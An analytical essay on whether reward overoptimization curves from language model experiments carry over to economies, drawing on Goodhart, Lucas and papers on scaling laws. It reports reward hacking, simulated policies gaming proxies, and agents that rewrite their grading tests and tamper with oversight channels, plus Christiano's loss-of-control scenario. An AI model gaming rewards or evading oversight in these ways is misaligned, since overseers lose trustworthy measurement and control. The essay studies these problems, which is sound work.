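# Whether laboratory reward overoptimization curves can be extrapolated to economies

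## The claim about economies and what would support it

In reward overoptimization, an AI system trained to raise an imperfect score first gets better at what people want from it. If training goes on long enough, it gets worse again while the score keeps rising. Researchers have measured this pattern and fitted curves to it. Economies also rely on imperfect scores, such as profit, exam results and minutes spent on a website, and some writers expect that as AI gets better at raising these scores, economies will follow the same pattern. Whether the curves support that expectation is a question about extrapolation, which economists and philosophers of science worried about long before language models existed.

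Suppose the manager of a call centre wants customers' problems solved. That is the target, meaning what people actually want from a system, whether or not anyone can measure it. Solved problems are hard to count, so the manager pays staff by calls finished per hour. That is the proxy, the measurable score that staff optimize in place of the target. At the start, each worker finishes six calls an hour and solves five problems. A small bonus leads workers to drop the small talk and learn the common answers, and they now finish eight calls and solve six problems. The proxy has risen by two and the target by one, and the difference between those gains is called the gap. A large bonus leads workers to transfer hard cases or let the line drop. They finish twelve calls and solve four problems, so the gap measured from the start is seven. The turning point is the amount of optimization beyond which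 the target falls while the proxy still rises, and it lies somewhere between the two bonuses. Overoptimization means going past that point. A growing gap is not enough to show overoptimization, because the gap also grew under the small bonus, when customers were better off than before.

In the laboratory, a language model takes the place of the call centre's staff. The proxy is a reward model, a second model trained on comparisons between answers to score new ones. Asking people to judge every answer would be too expensive, so the experimenters use a larger, fixed model in place of human judgement and treat its score, the gold reward, as the target. As they push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the gold reward rises for a while, flattens, and then falls. The curves are smooth enough to fit with a simple formula,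 and the gold reward peaks higher when the reward model is larger.

### Goodhart's remark and Lucas's critique

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Central banks that wanted to control inflation began to guide policy by the quantity of money, which they could hope to manage. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would explain some of that, but Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the central banks had chosen. The banks called these measures "monetary targets", but in the vocabulary used here they were proxies, and low inflation was the target. In July 1975, Goodhart told a Reserve Bank of Australia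 conference in Sydney that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central banking blog, Goodhart describes the line as a throwaway joke that rested on "some limited empirical observation". Selection partly explains that observation, since anyone who picks the best-looking of several noisy relationships should expect it to look somewhat weaker afterwards, whether or not anyone puts pressure on it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, distinguishes the law from the worry that a correlation was spurious all along, arguing that the regularities Goodhart had in mind were real but depended heavily on the institutions of the period that produced the data.

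Goodhart's remark is also weaker than people often take it to be. He was talking about a relationship that stops holding. Once it has stopped, inflation might get worse, improve or stay where it was. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", also leaves the outcome open, and neither version includes a turning point.

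A year after the Sydney conference Robert Lucas supplied a theory of why such relationships fail. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, took aim at the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. In simplified notation, those models had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy, ε random shocks, and θ a set of coefficients that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, an economist feeds each one in as x and reads off y. The exercise makes sense only if θ stays put when x changes. But θ summarizes how people decide what to buy, sell and invest, and those decisions depend on what people expect policy to be. If policy follows a new rule, people learn the rule and decide differently, and θ moves.

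Lucas's best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Sellers see the price of their own good rise and cannot tell at once whether customers want more of it or all prices are rising. They assume it is partly each and produce a little more. Total output then exceeds its trend by a coefficient k times the difference between actual and expected inflation. If everyone in a country expects inflation of 2 percent, output is high in years when inflation happens to reach 4 percent, and a statistician who plots the data finds a stable trade-off. But if the government responds by holding inflation at 4 percent permanently, people soon expect 4 percent and the extra output disappears. The coefficient can change too. In Lucas's model, k shrinks as the general price level becomes more erratic, because sellers learn to attribute more of any price rise to general inflation.

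The models still forecast well in the short term. Lucas praised this record and pointed out that forecasters achieved it by constantly refitting their equations. He objected that a good fit is no evidence about what would happen under an untried policy. The same objection counts against using a laboratory curve to set policy. If a regulator read a turning point off the curve and capped how hard firms could optimize some measure, the firms would respond to the cap, but the curve comes from a system that had no cap.

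The Lucas critique has limits. People who forecast by a robust rule of thumb may keep using it when policy changes, in which case the coefficients still hold. Lucas also thought economists could hope to predict the effects of a policy rule that everyone had discussed and understood. His argument covers the people being controlled, and Goodhart adds that the authorities want to be seen to meet a target they have announced, so they may ignore manipulation they notice.

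### Writers who expect it of whole societies

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then an AI alignment researcher at OpenAI, makes the best-known case that societies will go this way. In his example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. This method can't be used to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick signal shows that the help has succeeded. Trial and error therefore favours goals that are easy to measure over short periods. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the advantage these goals already have.

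He then lists proxies that work today but that he expects to stop tracking what people want. Corporate profit reflects value delivered to consumers, until it comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints at first by preventing crime and later by suppressing the complaints. Legislators go from addressing problems to managing how the public perceives them. He expects people to notice and, for a while, to respond by improving the proxies and adding ad hoc restrictions. Later the system becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning to repair, and the repair work passes to processes that also optimize something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people "really will be getting richer for a while". In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he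 compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that somehow nothing ever happens.

In terms of the call centre example, Christiano predicts a growing gap, then a period of repair, and eventually a turning point. He gives no dates or quantities, and he argues from incentives and complexity rather than from a fitted curve. Carl Shulman, commenting under Christiano's post, doubted that the period of repair would last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as click-maximizing manipulation. If people had already lost the power to undo such problems, he thought they would lose control altogether.

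Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, comes much closer to claiming that the laboratory pattern itself carries over. He starts with overfitting, in which a model trained on a fixed set of examples at first improves on both those examples and new ones, but with further training keeps improving on the old examples while getting worse on the new. He considers this an instance of a general rule he calls the strong version of Goodhart's law, which says that optimizing a proxy effectively enough makes the thing it stands for worse. He means worse than if nobody had optimized at all, which is a stronger claim than that it eventually starts to decline. His social examples include cash bonuses for scientific papers, which lead to paper mills, and easy access to nutrient-rich food, which leads to obesity.

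Sohl-Dickstein calls the examples "possibly facile", and they are the weak part of his case. None of them tracks a target over time, so a reader cannot tell whether the target fell or only lagged behind its proxy. His own demonstration also complicates the rule. He fits models of three sizes to the same ten data points. The model with four parameters is too weak to overfit badly, and the one with 10,000 passes smoothly through every point. Only the model with ten parameters, just enough to hit every point, swings wildly between them. If the same pattern holds in societies, more optimizing power sometimes removes the problem, but nobody knows which of the three models an economy resembles. Sohl-Dickstein proposes building mathematical bridges from machine learning to economics and political science, but he presents this as work for someone to do and jokes that his suggestions make it sound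 easy.

The most direct objection to Christiano came later in 2019, in grue_slinky's LessWrong post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*. It argues that people try a new tool everywhere and soon learn where it fails, usually without much harm. Its example is the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a fast method for finding the best solution to problems with many linear constraints. When he later used it to plan his own diet, the program prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer was 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. The post also argues that machine learning was already in wide use by the end of the 2010s without any sign of Christiano's scenario, and questions why the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable goals should matter more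 than, say, whether a task has a large dataset.

Readers replied that the scenario concerns a world in which AI runs most of the economy (one put it above 90 percent), which has no precedent. A commenter also replied that Dantzig's program only gave advice, so he could read the menu before eating anything, whereas the mistakes of a system that acts by itself take effect in the world and are subtler. The same commenter gave social media as a current example, citing computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that algorithms built to maximize clicks change users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The commenter also reported that Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, had answered that the company changed this some time before.

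In the diet story, the program did overoptimize, immediately and absurdly. Dantzig avoided harm because he could see the result, could reject it without losing anything, and had the same judgement after reading the menu as before. So the two sides agree that hard optimization of a bad proxy goes wrong, but disagree about whether people will keep noticing and fixing it. The reply about 90 percent of the economy is a fair reading of Christiano, but it also means that hardly anything observable today could count against him.

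### Four strengths of claim

"The laboratory result applies to economies" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. The table uses the example of a bank that pays its loan officers by the number of loans they sign, although the target is a sound loan book.

| Strength | What carries over from the laboratory | Example for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The effect occurs | If the bonus is large enough, the loan book gets worse while the number of loans still rises |
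| Comparative | What makes the effect larger or smaller | A bonus that subtracts defaults can be larger before it does harm |
| Shape | The form of the curve | The soundness of the loan book, plotted against the amount of optimization, follows the laboratory formula with its own coefficients |
| Numerical | The coefficients | The loan book starts to get worse at the point the laboratory coefficients give |

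Experimental economists make a similar distinction. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that for most laboratory studies only the direction of an effect has to hold outside the laboratory, since experimenters are usually looking for general principles of behaviour. By that standard, if the numbers from the reward model experiments did not carry over to economies, this would undermine any use of them to predict when an economy will turn, but not the experiments themselves.

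An effect can even change sign from one population to another. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which two populations can differ: how much of each relevant factor they have, how strongly each factor acts, and the causal structure, including the form of the relationship between variables. In his example, extra tuition makes schooling more effective in one population but lowers scores in another, where classmates look down on the pupils who receive it and those pupils lose confidence. Adjusting for the amount of tuition would not help a forecaster who had the sign wrong. A numerical claim about economies needs a match at all three levels, or a known correction for each mismatch, but a claim that overoptimization exists in economies needs only some route by which pressure on the proxy ends up harming the target.

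### The extrapolator's circle

Anyone trying to establish such a match faces a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries*, calls the extrapolator's circle. People study a model system because they cannot directly study the target system, the one they care about. Before they trust the result, they have to show that the two are alike in the respects that matter. But to show that, they seem to need to know how causes work in the target system, and if they knew that, they would not have needed the experiment.

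Steel's solution is to compare only some of the steps. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, describes Steel's main example. Aflatoxins, poisons from mould, cause liver cancer in rats, but experiments had found no such effect in mice. Feeding them to people to find out which animal humans resemble would have been unethical, so researchers compared how each species breaks the poison down. The first stage is much the same in all three. At the second stage, mice detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Human cells in a dish also showed the same kind of mutation as the livers of exposed rats. The rat was therefore the better guide, and researchers did not have to trace the whole path from mould to tumour in humans.

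Khosrowi doubts that this helps much with policy. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some already had cancer, so researchers only had to work out whether one had caused the other. He calls this attributive extrapolation. Predictive extrapolation concerns an intervention that has not yet happened in the place of interest, so there are no later steps to inspect. Researchers often cannot tell from statistical data gathered beforehand how people will respond, and he suggests that they also use qualitative evidence. The claim about economies involves both kinds of extrapolation. Historical cases can help answer the attributive question of whether pressure on some existing measure has already done harm, but the effect of far stronger optimization by AI is a predictive question.

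An intervention can also change how the system under study works. Steel cites the anthropologist James Scott's account of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project made two rice harvests a year possible. At first almost everyone gained, including labourers without land. Then landowners found that two harvests left little time between crops and that renting combine harvesters was better than hiring labourers. Wages fell, and rich farmers cut back on the feasts and harvest bonuses they had used to keep workers loyal. A correct account of the village before the project would not have predicted this. For some villagers, a curve of welfare would have risen and then fallen, much as the gold reward does, but no one was gaming a score, so a similar curve is poor evidence of a similar cause.

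Economists have also debated how well the laboratory resembles the world. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) examines games in which volunteers divide money, often more generously than pure self-interest would suggest. Levitt and List name five influences on behavior in these games, besides money, that may differ outside the laboratory: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. In their model, a person's utility from an action is the sum of a moral payoff and a wealth payoff. Scrutiny and social norms lower the moral payoff of a selfish act, while higher stakes usually make wealth count for more relative to fairness. Since volunteers know that an experimenter is watching, the model implies that people will be more generous in the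 laboratory than in places where nobody watches.

Levitt and List's subjects were people, whereas the reward model experiments optimize a language model, so the five factors do not transfer as a checklist. Their method of identifying how two settings differ, and then working out the direction of each difference's effect, still applies. A call centre worker may refuse to hang up on a crying customer whatever the bonus. Such scruples would delay the turning point in a human organization, though less so as the bonus grows. Levitt and List also mention that, outside the laboratory, sophisticated parties may design institutions to exploit the predictable mistakes of the people they deal with, which would have the opposite effect. A bank can lobby over how its regulator measures risk, whereas the language model in the reward model experiments cannot influence which reward model scores it.

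Four differences between the experiments and a society matter most for the claim about economies. First, the basic experiment uses one reward model for the whole run, while people replace measures that have gone bad. Second, a single optimizer optimizes against that reward model, while firms, parties and schools compete, each optimizing against its own measures. Third, the gold reward is fixed, but people's goals change, sometimes because of what they have been sold. Fourth, the language model's output cannot alter the model that supplies the gold reward. In a society, optimization can act on all the evaluators, meaning the raters, auditors, regulators, customers and voters who judge results or set the proxy.

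## What the laboratory curves show

The curves come from experiments at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to know how hard a developer can safely optimize a language model against a learned score. They used a gold reward instead of human judges because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements.

### How the experiment works

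Gao and colleagues began with language models of the GPT-3 family that had already been trained on human-written examples to follow instructions. The model being optimized, called the policy, had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. The gold model, which supplies the gold reward, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project.

The policy then generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled the answer it scored higher in each pair as the better one. This produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers kept a tenth for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The proxies were all smaller than the gold model and learned from a limited sample of its labels, so they all made mistakes.

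Finally, they optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, in two ways. In best-of-n, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The policy does not change. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy's parameters step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), except that the feedback comes from the gold model. At each stage the researchers recorded the proxy score and the gold reward. They set the starting policy's average to zero and scaled the gold reward so that one unit is one standard deviation.

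One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, a single draw gave a confused answer about mussels. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold reward of -0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold reward of 0.55 was the highest of all. The gold reward on a single question is erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only when the researchers average over many questions. An economy usually has only one history, so there are no others to average it with.

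### Two formulas and their turning points

To draw a curve, the researchers quantified optimization with KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized system's behaviour has moved from its starting behaviour. It compares each answer's probability under the optimized system with its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the answers the optimized system produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If someone keeps only answers of a kind that the starting policy produces one time in twenty, the KL divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n.

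They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gold reward, and found that these formulas fitted well:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a determines the initial gain, and b determines how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold reward R peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It falls back to zero at d = a/b, twice as far out as the peak. In an invented example with a = 1 and b = 0.2, R peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. Beyond d = 5, the optimized system's answers are worse on average than they would be without any optimization, as Sohl-Dickstein's strong version of Goodhart's law predicts. The table converts this example into numbers of draws.

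| Draws per question (n) | KL divergence in nats | d | Gold reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

More than half of the possible gain comes from the first four draws. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 reduces the gain by only 0.09. In this example, someone using best-of-n could easily pass the turning point but would never in practice lose the whole gain, because that would take about 200 billion draws for every question.

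For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where R equals b times d. The gold reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's value of d. Because a/b is in an exponent, small errors in the coefficients can move the peak a long way. If a = 1 and b rises from 0.20 to 0.22, the best-of-n peak moves from d = 2.5 to about 2.3, but the reinforcement learning peak moves from about 55 to 35, or from about 3,000 nats of KL divergence to 1,200. These coefficients are also invented, but dating an economy's turning point with this formula would require very precise values of a and b.

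The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues knew this and tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope but predicted unseen data much worse. They also tried power laws, which need an extra coefficient, and the best fits closely resembled the logarithmic formula. They found both formulas by testing candidates on the data and didn't derive them from a theory of how proxies fail. A claim that economies follow the same shape therefore has only the fit to support it.

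The strongest evidence for the fit is that the best-of-n formula predicted data the researchers had not yet collected. They chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the curve they found when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they also fitted a formula to the early part of each curve and compared the result with the later part, but they had already seen the later data when they chose that formula.

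The best-of-n prediction is impressive, but the sixtyfold increase in draws extends the curve by only about 30 percent in d, with the same kind of policy, proxy and gold model throughout. As with the forecasting models that Lucas criticized, this success doesn't show what would happen under an untried policy.

The proxy score was harder to predict than the gold reward. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for it, and the formulas they tried underestimated it at high KL divergence. The gap between the proxy score and the gold reward was therefore also harder to predict than the gold reward itself.

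### What moves the turning point

When Gao and colleagues made the reward model larger while keeping the policy and the data the same, *b* shrank smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, *a* stayed almost the same. The gold reward therefore peaked later and higher, and the trend was regular enough to predict the peak for a given reward model size.

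More comparisons also raised the gold reward, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over a small set of comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while one pass over four times as many improved it substantially.

The researchers expected a policy with 6 billion parameters to exploit the proxy sooner than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. The experiment doesn't support the assumption, held by many people who worry about economies, that more capable optimizers will reach the turning point earlier.

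That study compared only two policy sizes, however, and later studies disagree with it and with each other. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that their smallest model deteriorated almost immediately while larger ones held up better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got the opposite result in one of their two conditions. They trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges. When the judge reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the roughly 460 training steps, while the policy with 4 billion peaked around step 320 and the one with 8 billion around step 130. When the judge gave only a verdict, the larger policies did better. Part of the disagreement may arise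 because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, and a larger policy may change more in each step. Even for language models, nobody yet knows whether a larger optimizer reaches the turning point earlier or later.

Raychev and colleagues also found that a proxy that agrees better with the target on ordinary cases can be worse to optimize against. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories. On a fixed set of such stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with it more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold evaluator. One judge's agreement rose from 79.2 percent partway through its training to 82.3 percent later, but the earlier version was better to train against.

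Gao and colleagues guessed, on weak evidence, that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization. The 2026 result is evidence against this as a general rule. However, the gold evaluator in that study also gives only verdicts, so it may share biases with the verdict-only judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the verdict-only side 42 times, close to the 40 expected by chance. If the result is real, it matters outside the laboratory because organizations often choose a measure by how well it tracked the target in past records, before anyone optimized it.

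### KL divergence as a yardstick

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to go past it. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at each step, building on the last, and its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also drift in ways that raise the KL divergence but affect neither score, for instance by preferring one synonym to another. A small, well-aimed change can affect the scores substantially while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence gives clean trends within one method but is unsuitable for comparing methods.

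OpenAI made the same point in an explanatory post on best-of-n. In tasks such as summarization, its researchers could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats, but OpenAI warned that "not all nats are equal".

So distances on the horizontal axis aren't comparable between two optimization methods, even in the same laboratory with the same policy, proxies and target. A bank that replaces a bonus with a promotion contest also changes its optimization method. Nobody can say how many nats of optimization either scheme produces, because that would require knowing the probability of everything the loan officers might do before and after it was introduced.

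Gao and colleagues considered using the proxy score itself as the axis. On that axis the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap and ends with a higher peak. An economist would find this axis more convenient, because profits and exam results are on record. But the formulas use d, and the researchers had no satisfactory formula for converting proxy scores into d. Proxy scores also have no common unit across systems.

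Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had treated as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper limit. Suppose a model can answer only yes or no, with equal probability, and the proxy scores yes higher. The divergence from the starting behaviour can't exceed that of always saying yes, which is log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. For long answers that almost never repeat, the formula is nearly exact, so this correction probably matters little for most prompts in the 2022 experiments. It would matter more for an organization choosing among a handful of options.

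A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even with a penalty on KL divergence. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty does help, but they note that heavy tails are common in real-world data.

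Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), proposed chi-squared divergence instead, which counts behaviour that was very rare at the start much more heavily. With r as the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the starting behaviour, and both gains in standard deviations, they proved that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r

If r is 0.8 and the proxy has gained 2, a divergence of 4 guarantees a true gain of at least 1. At a divergence of 16, the lower limit is -0.5, so the target may have fallen. This result gives a lower limit on the true gain rather than a curve, and it too requires a full description of the starting behaviour.

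### Which parts of the result lasted

The same rise and fall has turned up in many other settings. Rafailov and colleagues looked for it in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used three such algorithms to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. In place of the gold reward, they measured performance by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. Performance rose and then fell under all three algorithms. When the models were allowed to move far, they produced their best summaries after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

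The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, which surprised the researchers. It had half the error of a formula quadratic in the KL divergence. But a formula quadratic in d, the same type as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The two 2022 formulas therefore cannot both be specific to their methods, and data from around the peak may not be enough to distinguish them. They differ well past the peak, and forecasts of severe overoptimization depend on that part of the curve. In one condition, the largest model with an algorithm called IPO, there was little or no downturn to fit.

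The downturn also depends on details of the method. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance under ordinary best-of-n rises and then falls as n grows, but keeps improving when the proxy's score includes a penalty for unfamiliar answers.

*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical account of training, describes overoptimization in a run where the proxy was a hand-written sum of points for searching, citing sources, using the right format and being correct. The model learned to collect the easier points. Reward and accuracy rose together at first, but later the reward stood at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. Overoptimization evidently doesn't require a learned reward model. This supports extrapolating from the laboratory to bonuses and league tables, whose rules are also written by hand.

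The most substantial revision concerns the amount of data, where the 2022 trends were untidy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence that the developer allows.

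Aouad and colleagues assume that the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N such answers beats the average by about σ√(2 log N). A budget of K nats allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K answers, so the gain can't exceed σ√(2K). But M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, which also limits the gain to roughly σ√(2 log M), however large the budget. Aouad and colleagues proved both limits and constructed a procedure whose gain is within a constant factor of the lower of the two. They advise increasing K in proportion to log M, because a smaller budget misses improvements and a larger one risks overoptimization.

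The researchers tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in pairs. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tried best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers for each, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit to √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M itself. For the largest proxy, the fit to √log M explained 97.2 percent. The results were similar when they reweighted the answers to imitate reinforcement learning. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, the figure for √log M fell to around 95 or 96 percent.

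These experiments are good evidence that extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns. When the number of comparisons rises 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √log M rises by only 40 percent. The exact form of the relationship is less certain. A line in log M explained 99.0 percent of the variation for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. Each fit also used only ten trained proxies.

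The new law also leaves out the decline after the peak, which is the part of the curve that worries people most. As K grows, √min(log M, K) rises and then stays flat, so it describes how high the peak can be but not how fast the target falls afterwards. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with actual training of the policy as future work.

### How often the target falls, and how suddenly

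The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the eventual fall in quality a "structural guarantee" of optimizing simplified scores. That claim is stronger than the experiments support. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible curves for methods such as best-of-n. The true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Only the second has the turning point seen in the 2022 curves.

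Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, counted how often a downturn occurs. They used small simulated problems, such as crossing a grid or moving through a tree of choices, for which a computer can calculate the best behaviour exactly. For each problem, they drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random and mixed them in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded a downturn if the true reward ended below its earlier peak. This happened in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 cases.

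The one in five figure depends on how many of the proxies lay close to the true reward. Nobody knows the corresponding mixture for the measures that societies use, so the figure can't be taken as the chance for a real measure. But the experiment does show that an imperfect proxy need not lead to overoptimization, even under the strongest pressure available.

Overoptimization curves are not always as smooth as the 2022 ones, either. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies for four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They then trained increasingly large policies on these proxies. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the policy grew, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly at some size.

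In one traffic simulation, the policy controls cars joining a motorway. The target is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. Smaller policies merge their cars into the traffic, which slows the other drivers slightly. Above a certain size, the policy stops its cars on the slip road. Average speed rises because the many cars already on the motorway no longer have to make room, but the cars on the slip road never reach their destinations.

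The COVID setting is closer to government. A simulated policymaker tightens or loosens restrictions based on test results in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. When the proxy left out political cost, larger policy networks imposed restrictions much earlier. This kept hospital use and average restrictions low, but it restricted people before they could see much sign of infection, which raises the political cost in the true reward.

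A forecaster who had seen only the smaller traffic policies would have had little reason to expect parked cars. Pan and colleagues also conclude that extending visible trends will not catch every case. The jumps they found appeared as policy size increased, so they don't contradict the smooth curves that Gao and colleagues found when they increased optimization against one proxy. Averaging may also help explain why those curves are smooth. If a language model discovers a different trick for each of a thousand prompts, at a different time for each, the average will look smooth even if every change is sudden. An economy in which most firms discover the same trick in the same year would look more like the motorway results, with a sudden jump.

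### The limits its authors set

Gao and colleagues used a synthetic target, a gold model of the same type as the proxies, and warned that reward models may resemble one another too much for the results to carry over to real settings. They saw similar-looking curves in WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, but took all their measurements in one environment.

The setup also leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want. In RLHF, a proxy can fail to predict the raters' choices, and the raters can choose something that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention an example of the second failure, a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Their own experiment can produce only the first, because it defines the gold model's preferences as the target. They call the absence of the second the main limitation of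 their work. This omission is large for an economy, since customers and voters also judge by appearances.

The policies also did not try to manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do so, but expected that later systems might manage it, and warned that the trends might then break down, perhaps abruptly. They therefore advised caution in extrapolating from the results, even to future AI systems, which are much closer to their experiment than an economy is. By April 2026, the survey by Wang and colleagues listed software agents that rewrite the tests meant to grade them and tamper with the channels through which people observe them.

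## Why the curves bend, and which causes are general

The fitted formulas don't explain why the gold reward turns down. If the reason is specific to language models, there is no reason to expect economies to follow the same path. Some of the laboratory findings clearly can't be applied to economies unchanged. For example, the effect of the reward model's size has no direct equivalent for an exam board, which has no parameter count. But an explanation based on noise, scarce resources or a very large number of options would apply to any optimizer that meets its assumptions.

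### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimization can break the relationship between a proxy and its target.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the target plus noise. A company that hires the applicants with the best interview scores will choose some who were partly lucky on the day, so the new staff are on average less able than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable because no measure is exact.

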